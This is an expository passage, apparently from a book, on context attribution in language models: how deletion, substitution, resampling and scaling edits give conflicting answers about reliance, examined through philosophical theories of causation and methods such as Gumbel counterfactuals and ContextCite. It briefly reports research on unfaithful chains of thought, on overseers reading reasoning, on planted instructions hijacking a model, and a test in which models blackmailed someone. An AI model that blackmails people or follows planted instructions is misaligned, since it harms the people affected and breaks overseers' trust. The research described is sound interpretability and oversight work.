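# Which Counterfactual Defines Whether a Language Model Relied on Part of Its Context

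## What it means to ask whether a model used a passage

Context attribution is machine-learning research into which parts of a language model's input affected its output. Researchers usually use a counterfactual method, in which they change part of the input, run the model again and check whether the answer changes. They can remove the text, scramble it, replace it, or leave it in place and weaken its influence. These changes often lead to different conclusions about the same answer, so anyone who claims that a model relied on a text has to choose which change to test.

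### How a model gets from context to answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook of the field, use the phrase "so long and thanks for", after which the model in their illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write text, the system picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and computes a new set of probabilities for the word after that. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or fragments of words.) The probability of a whole answer Y to an input X is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

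p(Y | X) = p(y₁ | X) · p(y₂ | X, y₁) · p(y₃ | X, y₁, y₂) · …

The context is all the input a model has when it produces the next token, including the instructions, the question, any documents and the text the model has already written.

Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which h is the vector at one position and ℓ counts the layers:

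h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

The model turns the last of these vectors into probabilities for the next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its internal activations. It recomputes them for every context, while its weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same.

Attention is the step at which the vector for one token picks up information from earlier tokens. In the simplified version that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, give first, the output at position i is a weighted sum of the vectors up to that position:

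a(i) = Σ α(i,j) · x(j), for all j ≤ i

The weights α(i,j) add up to 1, and a larger weight means a larger contribution from token j. Real models have many "attention heads" in each layer, each with its own weights. If a document in the context affects the answer, it does so through attention. A researcher with access to the model's internals can reduce or block attention to the document without changing the text.

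Reliance is hard to read directly from attention weights because a model's attention heads can focus on different passages. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which the small model Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about the shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One head put high weight on the three field-goal distances in the report, while two others put theirs on passages with no visible bearing on the question. Simple averages over heads are unreliable, so the paper's method deletes random pieces of context, measures how the output changes, and learns from the results how far to trust each head. The method uses attention to predict the result of a counterfactual with little computation, so it still requires choosing a counterfactual.

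A model can also answer from parametric memory, which is information stored in its weights during training that it can state without help from the context. Given "The capital of Hungary is", it will probably continue with "Budapest" even with no document. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) set memory against context in 31 models by putting a false statement, for example about a country's capital, before a question about the same fact. Whether the models gave the memorised answer depended heavily on details that should not matter. Rewording the question, with the false statement unchanged, moved the rate of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points (the paper's abstract puts the maximum at 80). These results make it hard to see trust in the context as a fixed trait of a model.

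The two kinds of context that matter most in what follows are retrieved evidence and the chain of thought. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents or the web and places what it finds in the context before the model answers. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) noted in *ClashEval* that most commercial chatbots already worked this way. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Once written, it becomes part of the context, so one can ask whether the answer relied on a line of reasoning just as one can ask about a document.

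### Reliance, faithfulness, necessity, sufficiency

Reliance here means that an output depends on, or came from, a particular piece of context. Many researchers build one counterfactual into the definition. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a model "influenced" by some tokens, they mean that removing the tokens would substantially affect what it generates, and they measure the influence of a source s as a drop in log-probability:

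log p(Y | X) − log p(Y | X without s)

This convention is still in use. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (November 2026) is about estimating such "leave-one-out" values with fewer runs of the model. The convention is reasonable, but it settles the question at issue by definition, so the chapters below use "reliance" without specifying the kind of change.

Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation or a citation and what actually produced the output. A chain of thought is unfaithful if it presents a calculation as the basis for an answer that was produced some other way. Many papers also use the word for adherence to the supplied text. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*. They took summaries of real clinical trials and replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, a household object or a poison. The nine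 models they tested mostly went along with the altered evidence. When the treatment was a SIM card, one model suggested in its reasoning that the term might refer to some flat, possibly absorbable material. Adherence to the text is separate from whether the written reasoning matched the process behind the answer, which is what "faithfulness" refers to from here on.

The final answer alone doesn't show whether a model used a passage. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe a retrieved page that wrongly claims cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. A model that answers "no" may have detected the conflict and rejected the page, or it may have ignored the page and answered from memory.

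Reliance can also be divided into necessity and sufficiency. A piece of context is necessary if the output is lost without it, and sufficient if that piece alone is enough to produce the output. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) measure both in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They first measure how much a model's accuracy rises when it gets the full context instead of none. Sufficiency is the share of that gain that the top-ranked segments recover on their own, and necessity is the share that disappears when those segments are removed and the rest are kept. The two scores can differ widely. With only the three segments that a method called TracLLM ranked highest, the model Qwen3-32B recovered all of the gain, yet removing those three from the full context eliminated only 44% of it. The remaining segments could evidently supply much of the same information.

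### The edits

Five kinds of change come up repeatedly.

- Deletion removes a piece of context, or blocks the model from reading it.
- Corruption destroys the content without supplying a coherent alternative, for instance by putting noise or filler where a number was.
- Substitution puts in coherent text with different content. Ideally nothing else changes: *MemoReason* (2026) builds factual and fictitious documents from the same templates, so that the structure of the document and the logic of the question stay fixed.
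- Resampling applies to text the model wrote itself, such as a step in a chain of thought. The researcher has the model write that step again and uses the new version, which is by construction something the model could have written at that point.
- Scaling leaves the text alone and turns its influence up or down by degrees, for example by shrinking the attention weights on it.

Each of these changes does more than remove the passage. Even filler text can affect the answers. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens of prose about plant cells between a false statement and the question, the share of answers that followed the false statement rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, a mid-sized model, but fell in some other model families.

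### A worked example: the 40 mg leaflet

Suppose a model's context includes a patient information leaflet that lists the maximum daily dose of a drug as 40 mg. A user asks for the maximum dose, and the model answers "40 mg" with probability 0.96. A researcher then makes four changes, one at a time, and records the probability of the same answer after each. The numbers in this example are invented.

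| Edit | What the model has to work with | Probability of "40 mg" | Effect (0.96 minus that probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leaflet with "40 mg" | 0.96 | – |
| Deletion | No leaflet | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Corruption | Leaflet with the number garbled | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Substitution | Leaflet with "60 mg" | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Scaling | Original leaflet, attention to it halved | 0.94 | 0.02 |

Resampling is left out here because the model did not write the leaflet. It would be relevant if the model had first written a line of reasoning, such as "the leaflet gives 40 mg", and the question was whether the answer relied on that line.

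The model hardly relied on the leaflet if we measure reliance by deletion, but relied on it almost entirely if we measure by substitution. Deleting the leaflet lowers the answer's probability by only six points because the figure is in the model's parametric memory, while putting a different number in the leaflet all but eliminates the answer. If any drop above 0.10 counts as reliance, the four counterfactuals give two yeses and two noes for the same model, leaflet and answer. Switching to log-probabilities, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, doesn't help. The effects become roughly 0.06, 0.56, 2.48 and 0.02, in the same order, and they disagree just as much.

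The deletion and substitution figures can both be correct because they make different comparisons. The deletion figure compares the leaflet with no leaflet, and it is small because the model can supply the dose from memory. The substitution figure compares a leaflet that lists 40 mg with one that lists 60 mg, and it is large because the model mostly stops answering "40 mg" when the leaflet gives another number. Whether the model relied on the leaflet has no single answer until we specify the alternative, which philosophers of causation call the contrast.

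The other two rows need more careful interpretation. When the number is garbled, the model often declines to give a dose, so much of the 0.41 drop reflects its response to a damaged document. A model that never declined might show a much smaller drop. The 0.02 for scaling shows only that half the usual attention is nearly enough. It doesn't show what would happen with no attention, because the effect of reducing attention may not be linear.

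The table shows that the leaflet isn't necessary for the model to answer "40 mg" in this case. Sufficiency is harder to test, because the model would need to have the leaflet without its memory of the drug, and editing the context can't delete that memory. The closest alternative is to use a leaflet for a fictitious drug, about which the model has nothing stored. The substitution row is only partial evidence of sufficiency, since it records that "40 mg" went away but not whether "60 mg" replaced it.

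Wu and colleagues ran a real version of this experiment on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The question was the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, for which the reference document gave 30 mg. Without the document the model answered 20. With it, the answer was 30. The researchers then altered the number in the document:

| Dose in the document (mg) | GPT-4o's answer (mg) |
|---|---|
| no document | 20 |
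| 3 | 20 |
| 12 | 20 |
| 30 (original) | 30 |
| 45 | 45 |
| 300 | 20 |

The model's memory and the document disagree here, so deletion does reveal reliance, unlike in the invented case. But substitution covers many counterfactuals, one for each replacement value. All four replacements moved the answer away from 30, but only one moved it to the replacement number. With the other three, the model gave the same answer as with no document. Specifying the type of edit is therefore not always enough, and one may also have to specify the replacement value.

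### Who needs to know

According to *TokenShapley* (2025), a person reading a cited answer wants to know whether the response is correct and which part of the context led to it. A deletion score can mislead that reader. Trinh and colleagues point out that a passage that supports the answer may score close to zero because the model already had the fact in its weights, and that a system that relies on the score may then discard the evidence the reader needs to check the answer. Their example is a line of software documentation about a function that works in one version of a library. In the leaflet case, the score would be 0.06, but a careful patient should still look at the leaflet.

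Developers often want to know the effect of deleting a passage, for example when deciding whether to drop it from the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used predicted deletion effects to prune unimportant parts of the context, and the answers improved on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. A developer who suspects that a planted instruction in a web page has hijacked the model may care more about how the model would respond to other planted text.

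An overseer who reads a model's chain of thought to find out why it acted as it did, perhaps in order to stop it, needs to know whether the written reasoning affected what the model did. Chen and colleagues had models write out a five-step comparison of the retrieved claim with their own prior answer. Accuracy on misleading documents rose for Gemini-2.5-Flash and, by smaller margins, for three Claude models, but damaging the written steps strongly affected the final answer only for Gemini. The choice of edit matters here as well, because an overseer who tries only handwritten changes could conclude that the reasoning had little effect. In tests where a model had an opportunity to blackmail someone, *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that handwritten changes to the model's reasoning had effects near zero, while resampled replacements cut the blackmail rate by up to 100% for some of the targeted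 sentences.

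## What theories of causation require of a counterfactual

Handwritten edits and resampled edits can lead to opposite conclusions about the same line of reasoning, and running more of either won't show which to believe. Philosophers have argued for some fifty years about the general problem of what we imagine changing, and what we imagine staying the same, when we claim that one thing caused another. Their theories show how much a researcher has to specify before a result means anything, and why some edits are poor tests of what they are meant to test, but they don't single out one correct edit.

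### Dependence

David Lewis published the best-known counterfactual theory of causation in 1973. As presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the theory holds that an event e causally depends on a separate event c if e would not have occurred had c not occurred. For Lewis, this conditional is true if some possible world with neither c nor e is closer to the actual world than any world with e but not c. The closest worlds usually share our past until just before c, when a "small miracle" prevents c, and follow the ordinary laws from then on.

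When testing for causation, Lewis held the past fixed, so he ruled out what he called backtracking, which is reasoning from a change in a later event to a change in an earlier one. Suppose a model reads the leaflet that lists 40 mg, writes "the leaflet gives 40 mg" and then answers "40 mg". It would be backtracking to argue that if the model hadn't written that line, the leaflet must have listed another dose, and so the answer would have been different. The right counterfactual keeps the leaflet at 40 mg and removes only the line. Otherwise the leaflet's effect on the answer would be attributed to the line, since the leaflet affects both.

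Language models usually sample their words at random, so an answer that depended on a passage might still have appeared without it. Under Lewis's definition for chancy events, e depends on c if the chance of e would have been much lower without c. In the invented leaflet example, substitution makes the chance of the answer "much lower" on any ordinary reading, but deletion doesn't. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure a similar kind of dependence by degree, using the drop in log-probability, and they treat the absence of c as deletion.

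The difficulty for context attribution lies in the words "had c not occurred". A leaflet that lists 40 mg can be missing because there is nothing in its place, because the page is illegible, or because another leaflet is there instead. Lewis would take whichever alternative is closest to actuality, but he ranked worlds by how badly they break the laws of nature and how much history they share with ours, and those criteria don't rank prompts. Counting changed characters would make "60 mg" the nearest alternative, because it differs by one digit while deletion removes a whole page. That seems a poor reason to prefer substitution. (Lewis later moved to a theory of graded influence, which bears more on scaling.)

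### Interventions

The philosopher James Woodward developed a theory closer to laboratory practice. On his interventionist account, X causes Y if some intervention that changes X would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* defines the size of the effect as a difference, which one can write as

effect of x rather than x′ = E[Y | do(X = x), B] − E[Y | do(X = x′), B]

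Here E is the average value and B is the background circumstances. The notation do(X = x), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that something outside the system sets X to x. Setting X to x differs from observing that X is x. A barometer's reading predicts storms, but moving the needle by hand doesn't cause one. If Y is 1 when the model answers "40 mg" and 0 when it doesn't, the averages are probabilities, and the formula gives the effects in the leaflet example, with x′ as the edited version.

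Woodward put four conditions on an intervention, and text edits meet them to very different degrees.

The intervention has to fully determine X, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it. This is easy when X is a supplied document, because the researcher types the new text. When X is a line of the model's reasoning, the researcher has to overwrite what the model wrote. Adding an instruction such as "don't mention the leaflet" isn't enough, because the model still writes the line under the influence of the rest of the context. Strictly speaking, resampling the line also fails this requirement, because the new line depends on everything before it. That dependence does little harm if the earlier context is the same in both runs, and it also makes the new line plausible.

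The intervention must also not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. The encyclopedia's example is a placebo effect, in which patients recover because an experimenter gave them a pill, although the drug in it does nothing. Deleting a sentence from a prompt does more than remove information. Every later token moves to an earlier position, the prompt gets shorter, and the next sentence may stop making sense, as "This limit applies to adults" would if the sentence stating the limit were deleted. Any of these changes could alter the answer, and the researcher would then wrongly attribute the difference to the missing information. Fouilhé and colleagues changed answers drastically just by inserting irrelevant prose about plant cells. Defining X as the exact text of the prompt avoids the problem, because length and position are then part of X. But the result is then only about strings, and most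 people who ask whether a model relied on a leaflet want to know about the information in it.

The choice of edit must also not share a cause with the answer. Suppose a researcher tests hundreds of leaflets, garbling the dose for famous drugs and replacing it for obscure ones. A drug's fame affects the answer through what the model memorized in training, so any difference in answers between the two kinds of edit would partly reflect fame. Choosing the edits at random solves this problem. The condition is hard to violate if the researcher runs a single prompt with and without one edit, because the drug is the same in both runs.

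Finally, the intervention must leave the other causes of Y at their actual values, except those on the path from the edit through X to Y. The question, the instructions and the other documents must stay the same. A retrieval system violates this condition if it replaces a deleted document with the next search result. An ordinary second run of the model also violates it, because the random draws that pick the words also affect the output and differ between runs.

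No deletion removes a sentence's information and changes nothing else. The encyclopedia discusses a similar problem in physics. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but any physical process that moved the moon might also disturb the tides directly. Woodward answers that Newtonian theory still lets us calculate how the tides would change without that disturbance. Nobody has a theory of language models that allows the equivalent calculation, so researchers have to approximate. They can delete an irrelevant sentence of the same length as a control, or they can replace "40" with "60", which hardly disturbs length, position or grammar. The replacement clearly meets Woodward's conditions better than deletion does, but it makes a different comparison, so it helps only if that comparison is the relevant one.

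### Contrasts

Contrastive theories make the alternatives part of the causal relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) distinguishes three forms. One takes its inspiration from Bas van Fraassen's work on explanation and adds an alternative to the effect: c causes e rather than e*. Throwing a rock may cause a window to shatter rather than crack. Christopher Hitchcock added an alternative to the cause instead: c rather than c* causes e. His example is a moderate smoker who develops lung cancer. Compared with not smoking, moderate smoking causes cancer, and compared with heavy smoking it prevents it, so Hitchcock concluded that there is no such thing as the effect of moderate smoking on its own. Jonathan Schaffer uses both alternatives:

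c rather than c* causes e rather than e*

In *Causal Contextualism*, Schaffer gives a rough test for such claims: whether e* would have occurred if c* had occurred. He illustrates it with a railway switch that has three settings. "Broken" derails the train, "local" brings the passengers to the station slowly, and "express" brings them there fast. Someone sets the switch to local and the passengers arrive. That setting caused them to arrive if the alternative was broken, but not if the alternative was express.

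The leaflet works the same way. Suppose the model always gives its most likely answer. With the original leaflet (local), it answers "40 mg, according to the leaflet". With no leaflet (express), it answers "40 mg" from memory and mentions no source. With "60 mg" in the leaflet (broken), it answers "60 mg".

| Claim about the switch | Claim about the leaflet | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Local rather than broken caused arrival rather than derailment | "40 mg" rather than "60 mg" in the leaflet caused the answer 40 rather than 60 | True |
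| Local rather than express caused arrival rather than derailment | The leaflet rather than no leaflet caused the answer 40 rather than 60 | False |
| Local rather than express caused a slow arrival rather than a fast one | The leaflet rather than no leaflet caused a 40 with a source rather than a 40 without one | True |
| Local rather than broken caused a slow arrival rather than a fast one | "40 mg" rather than "60 mg" in the leaflet caused a 40 with a source rather than a 40 without one | False |

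The table shows that deletion can reveal reliance that a score based only on the dose would miss, because the leaflet affected how the model presented its answer.

The choice of alternative effect also matters in real data. In their dosage test, Wu and colleagues changed the document's 30 mg to 45 mg or 300 mg. GPT-4o stopped answering 30 in both cases, but it gave the document's new value only when that value was 45. So having 30 rather than 45 in the document caused GPT-4o to answer 30 rather than 45, but having 30 rather than 300 did not cause it to answer 30 rather than 300. A score that records only whether the original answer disappeared is the same in both cases.

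Another reason to give both causes and effects alternatives is that the same event can be both. In a row of dominoes, the fall of the second is an effect of the first fall and a cause of the third. If only causes had alternatives, or only effects, we would have to describe the second fall differently in each role, and we couldn't join the two causal claims into a chain.

Leaving the alternatives out of a causal claim is sometimes harmless. Weber and De Bal (2015), in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics*, discuss guinea pigs whose coats are black with the gene pairs BB or Bb and white with bb. For a black BB animal, the claim that BB caused its colour is true if the alternative is bb and false if it is Bb. But a white animal would have been black with either of the other pairs, so we can say that bb caused its colour without naming an alternative. Similarly, if a leaflet describes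 a fictitious drug that the model has no memory of, either deleting the leaflet or changing its figure will probably remove the answer, so we can say "the model relied on the leaflet" without specifying the change.

The usual objection to contrastivism is that everyday causal claims, such as "The short circuit caused the fire," sound complete without mentioning alternatives. Contrastivists reply that "Ann prefers chocolate" also sounds complete, although she must prefer it to something. Philosophers dispute whether conversational context supplies the missing alternatives, but researchers can avoid the question by stating the alternatives.

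### Keeping or rewriting the text in between

Models often write something between reading a passage and giving an answer. A researcher who edits the passage then has to decide whether to keep that text or let the model write it again. Let P(x, z) be the probability of the original answer when the passage is x and the text in between is z, and let z(x) be the text that the model writes after reading x. Applying the difference formula to an edit from x to x* gives three effects:

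total effect = P(x, z(x)) − P(x*, z(x*))

direct effect = P(x, z(x)) − P(x*, z(x))

indirect effect = P(x, z(x)) − P(x, z(x*))

For the total effect, the model rewrites everything after the edit. For the direct effect, the passage changes and the old reasoning stays. For the indirect effect, the passage stays and the researcher pastes in the reasoning that the model wrote after reading the other version. (Since the model writes at random, one would average over many samples of z.) Here are invented probabilities of "40 mg" for a model that reasons before it answers:

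| | Reasoning written from the 40 mg leaflet | Reasoning written from the 60 mg leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mg leaflet in the context | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| 60 mg leaflet in the context | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The total effect is 0.92, the direct effect 0.12 and the indirect effect 0.67. A researcher who changed the leaflet but kept the reasoning would conclude that the model hardly used the leaflet, even though the leaflet had already influenced the reasoning. The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.79, less than the total, because when only the leaflet or only the reasoning is changed, the other still partly supports the original answer. Keeping old text also creates a conflict that the model would rarely produce by itself, such as reasoning that quotes 40 mg from a leaflet that lists 60 mg, and some of the measured effect may be a reaction to that conflict.

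Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, measured the direct and total effects of sex on income in fictional census records written by two small models. Each record gave a person's sex early and their income near the end. For the direct effect, they changed the sex and kept the attributes in between, such as marital status and occupation. For the total effect, they had the model write those attributes again. With Llama 3 8B-Instruct, most incomes stayed the same or fell when men were changed to women, and stayed the same or rose when women were changed to men. The total effect varied more than the direct one. Men and women had the same median income in the original records, so comparing those medians would have missed the effect.

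Interpretability researchers measure the indirect effect of parts of a network. They do this with activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. In an example from *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), the researcher runs the model on "The managers", copies one component's activation into a run on "The manager", and measures how far the model shifts from "is" towards "are". As in the formula above, the input stays the same and only the intermediate value comes from the other run.

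Direct and indirect effects can cancel. If Z = bX and Y = aX + cZ, a one-unit change in X changes Y by a + bc, which is zero when a = −bc. Similarly, a user's hint that the answer is B might directly make a model more likely to answer B, but it might also lead the model to write reasoning against B. If these effects cancel, deleting the hint and regenerating both the reasoning and the answer leaves the probability of B unchanged, even though the hint affected the answer both directly and through the reasoning.

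### One output or outputs in general

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) distinguishes token causation, which relates particular events ("the drought caused the famine"), from type causation, which relates kinds of events ("drowsy driving causes crashes"). A similar distinction applies to reliance claims. Someone investigating why a model gave a patient the wrong dose is asking about one output. A developer deciding whether to keep the leaflet in the context cares about the distribution of outputs, and can run the model many times with and without the leaflet.

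A second run can't answer the investigator's question, because it uses new random draws and might have come out differently with no edit at all. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, put this in terms of Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning, which are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Editing a prompt and sampling again is an intervention, and it produces new, unrelated samples. To find out what this output would have been, one has to repeat the original draws, which Woodward's condition about leaving other causes unchanged would also require. (If the model always picks its likeliest word, there are no random draws and the problem disappears.)

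The Gumbel-max trick makes this possible by separating the randomness from the model's probabilities. For every token t in the vocabulary, the system draws a random number U(t) from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It then picks

next token = the t with the largest value of log p(t) + U(t)

The model samples each token t with probability exactly p(t). To generate a counterfactual, the researcher edits the text, lets the model compute new probabilities and reuses the old U values. Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the result with two tokens, A and B, whose probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The table adds noise values, U(A) = 0.2 and U(B) = 0.5, and a second possible edit.

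| Probabilities of A and B | Score of A | Score of B | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 (original) | −0.31 | −0.42 | A |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.16 | −0.70 | A |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.49 | −0.19 | B |

If the model originally picked A, an edit that raises A's odds against B never switches the choice to B. Chatzi and colleagues call this counterfactual stability. An edit that lowers A's odds switches only some of the outputs. If A's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.5, for example, one in six of the A outputs becomes B. In the leaflet example, if we pretend there are only two possible answers of one token each, deleting the leaflet lowers the probability of "40 mg" from 0.96 to 0.90, so one in sixteen of the "40 mg" answers would have been different without it. The developer learns that the leaflet adds six percentage points to the probability of "40 mg", while the investigator learns that it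 made no difference to fifteen in sixteen of these answers. If the system stored its noise, the investigator can also check whether a given answer is one of those fifteen in sixteen.

Chatzi and colleagues also had Llama 3 write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed the name in the first sentence to Maeve and generated the rest again. With new noise, the story diverged after a few words, as it probably would have with no change of name. With the original noise, it stayed identical for a while and then diverged, ending with the return of Maeve's lost love. The second result is much better evidence that the name mattered to that particular story. A practical limit is that each noise value is tied to a position in the output, so once the two versions are out of step by a word, the old noise is applied to different choices.

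A deeper problem is that the same probabilities are compatible with different counterfactuals. Imagine a sampler that draws a number between 0 and 1 and returns A if the number is below 0.6 and B otherwise. When an edit makes A and B equally likely, the sampler might return A for numbers below 0.5, or it might return A for numbers above 0.5. We can't tell from the outputs which rule is in use, because A comes up half the time either way. Yet one in six of the original As would have been B under the first rule, and five in six under the second. Ravfogel and colleagues offer a modest defence of the Gumbel version, based mainly on its simplicity and on precedent in the study of human choice. Chatzi and colleagues have a stronger case because they built the Gumbel sampler into their system, so their counterfactuals are facts about how that system works.

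Ravfogel and colleagues start from finished text instead, and sample noise values that would have led the model to write it. They used this method to test edits to a model's weights that are supposed to change a single fact. One edit to GPT2-XL, a small, old model, was meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. On unrelated sentences, the text that the edited model wrote with the same noise differed from the original by 10 to 15% in edit distance. In sentences about the Louvre, only 54.6% of the new versions mentioned Rome, and other details changed too. In one example, the founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date from 1308 to 1108. Editing a model's weights can therefore cause unintended changes, just as deleting a sentence can.

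Recovered noise is weaker evidence when a model didn't write the text. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) recovers noise from students' essays, changes the prompt to ask for a different score, and replays the noise to keep the new essay close to the original. This is useful for teaching, but it doesn't show what the student would have written.

### Why dependence need not chain

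One could test reliance in stages, by showing that the passage affected the reasoning and that the reasoning affected the answer. Lewis's theory seems to support this. He counted c as a cause of e if a chain of dependences leads from c to e, partly to deal with backup causes, so in his theory a cause of a cause is always a cause. Broadbent (2010) notes in *Causes of causes* that causation does appear to work this way.

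Counterfactual dependence often doesn't carry through a chain of events. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, suppose a model is asked whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. It reads a web page that wrongly claims it does, writes "the medical evidence contradicts this" and answers "no". Without the page, it would not have written the rebuttal, and with the page but no rebuttal, it would have answered "yes". But it would still have answered "no" without the page.

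Mueller argues that dependence usually doesn't chain inside neural networks, meaning that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. Dependence is guaranteed to chain if A can bring about every possible value of B and every causal path from A to C passes through B, conditions Mueller takes from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Neurons rarely meet either condition, because many others feed into each one and a signal can take many routes through a layer. An exception is the whole vector that passes from one layer to the next, since all the information has to go through it, but that vector is hard to interpret. Mueller's case study looks at how Pythia-70M, a tiny language model, continues numbered lists. An earlier analysis of what affected the model's final output had found an internal feature for "next in the sequence" but nothing that fed into it. When Mueller measured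 effects on that feature instead of on the output, he found features for particular numbers, for lists of numbers and for increasing sequences.

A written chain of thought isn't normally a bottleneck either, because attention lets the model access the passage directly when it answers. A researcher can make it one by removing the passage after the model finishes reasoning. Then, if the answer depends on the reasoning and the reasoning depends on the passage, the answer is more likely to depend on the passage too, but removing the passage also changes the system under study.

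Schaffer responds that dependence is transitive if the alternatives stay the same. Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, explain his argument with the case of a terrorist who is about to detonate a bomb with his right forefinger when a dog bites it off. He uses his left forefinger instead, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to press with his left finger rather than his right. Pressing with his left finger rather than walking away caused the explosion. The alternative to pressing with the left finger has changed from "pressing with the right" to "walking away", so on Schaffer's view the two claims don't combine to show that the bite caused the explosion. Montminy and Russo reject Schaffer's theory and accept the case as a real failure of transitivity. They think causation that consists in making a difference need not be transitive, while causation that transfers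 something, such as energy, is.

The knuckle example seems to contain the same shift. The page caused a rebuttal rather than reasoning that never mentions the page, and the rebuttal rather than agreement with the page caused the answer "no". Using the same alternative in both steps may still not be enough. Suppose a researcher keeps the page but pastes in the reasoning the model writes without it. The model might now answer "yes", because nothing in the reasoning warns against the page, although it answers "no" when the page is gone. The boulder example has the same structure, since standing upright is fatal only if the boulder is coming. To keep his principle, Schaffer would have to count the boulder's presence as part of the alternative to ducking. A researcher can avoid the issue by measuring the total effect directly, which means changing the page, having the model regenerate everything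 after it, and checking whether the answer is different.

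## Deleting the passage

Many researchers define a model's reliance on a passage as how far removing the passage lowers the probability of the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this definition in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* and point out that it gives a way to test attribution scores. If the scores are right, removing high-scoring passages should lower the probability of the output more than removing low-scoring ones. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) also use removal in *AttriBoT* and call it perhaps the simplest and most interpretable notion of importance.

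*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which looks for the text that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which looks for text that supports it. Deleting a passage tests for the first. Suppose a model misreads a sentence in a news article and writes something false. A search for supporting text would find nothing in the article, but deleting the misread sentence would make the false statement less likely, which shows where the error came from.

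### The leave-one-out score

The usual measure is the leave-one-out score, defined in the first chapter as the drop in the log-probability of the response R when a source s is removed. A score of 0.69 means the source doubled the probability of R, since log 2 is about 0.69. A negative score means the source made R less likely. The researcher has the model compute the probability of the original response instead of generating a new one, so the score involves no new random draws.

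A drop in log-probability is the log of a ratio of probabilities, and this particular ratio resembles a quantity from information theory. The pointwise mutual information between two outcomes is the log of how many times more probable one becomes once we know the other:

pmi(s; R) = log [ p(R | s) / p(R) ]

*When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) applies a version of this to machine translation, comparing a word's probability with and without the preceding sentences. In one example, "Your daughter? Your niece?" becomes "Votre fille? Votre nièce?" in French. French has a formal and an informal "your", and the second "Votre" scores highly because the earlier sentence shows which one to use. High scores also led the researchers to types of context dependence that earlier evaluations had missed, such as the choice between several past-tense forms in Spanish.

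The match with mutual information isn't exact. There, p(R) is an average over all the passages that might have appeared, weighted by how likely each one was. A model that reads a prompt with the passage missing instead computes the probability of R after that shorter prompt, which may be a kind of prompt it rarely saw in training. The translation researchers dealt with this by training a single model on anything from zero to three preceding sentences, so that it was used to inputs with and without context. Chatbots have presumably seen plenty of questions with no document attached, but it is less clear that they are equally used to paragraphs with one sentence missing.

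### ContextCite

Leave-one-out scoring needs one run of the model for each source, plus one for the full context. That adds up when the sources are sentences: the Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, one of the question sets that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, have 166 sentences on average and as many as 872. Their method, ContextCite, deletes many sentences at once and works out afterwards which ones mattered:

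1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random mask v, a list of d zeros and ones in which each source has an even chance of a one. Delete every source with a zero.
3. Have the model compute f(v), the probability of the original response given the remaining text.
4. Convert f(v) to a logit, log [f / (1 − f)]. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes them awkward to predict with a straight line, and logits have no such limits.
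5. Repeat with new masks, 32 times or more.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the mask: b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d. The weight wᵢ is the score of source i.

The linear model is a surrogate that approximates the language model's behaviour on this one response. ContextCite fits it with LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to Σ|wᵢ|. The penalty makes most of the weights exactly zero. Ordinary regression would need at least as many masks as there are sources, but if only k of the d sources matter, the number of masks LASSO needs grows roughly as k log d. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 masks were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two of the sentences accounted for most of the effect on the response, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of the effects of deleting each one separately.

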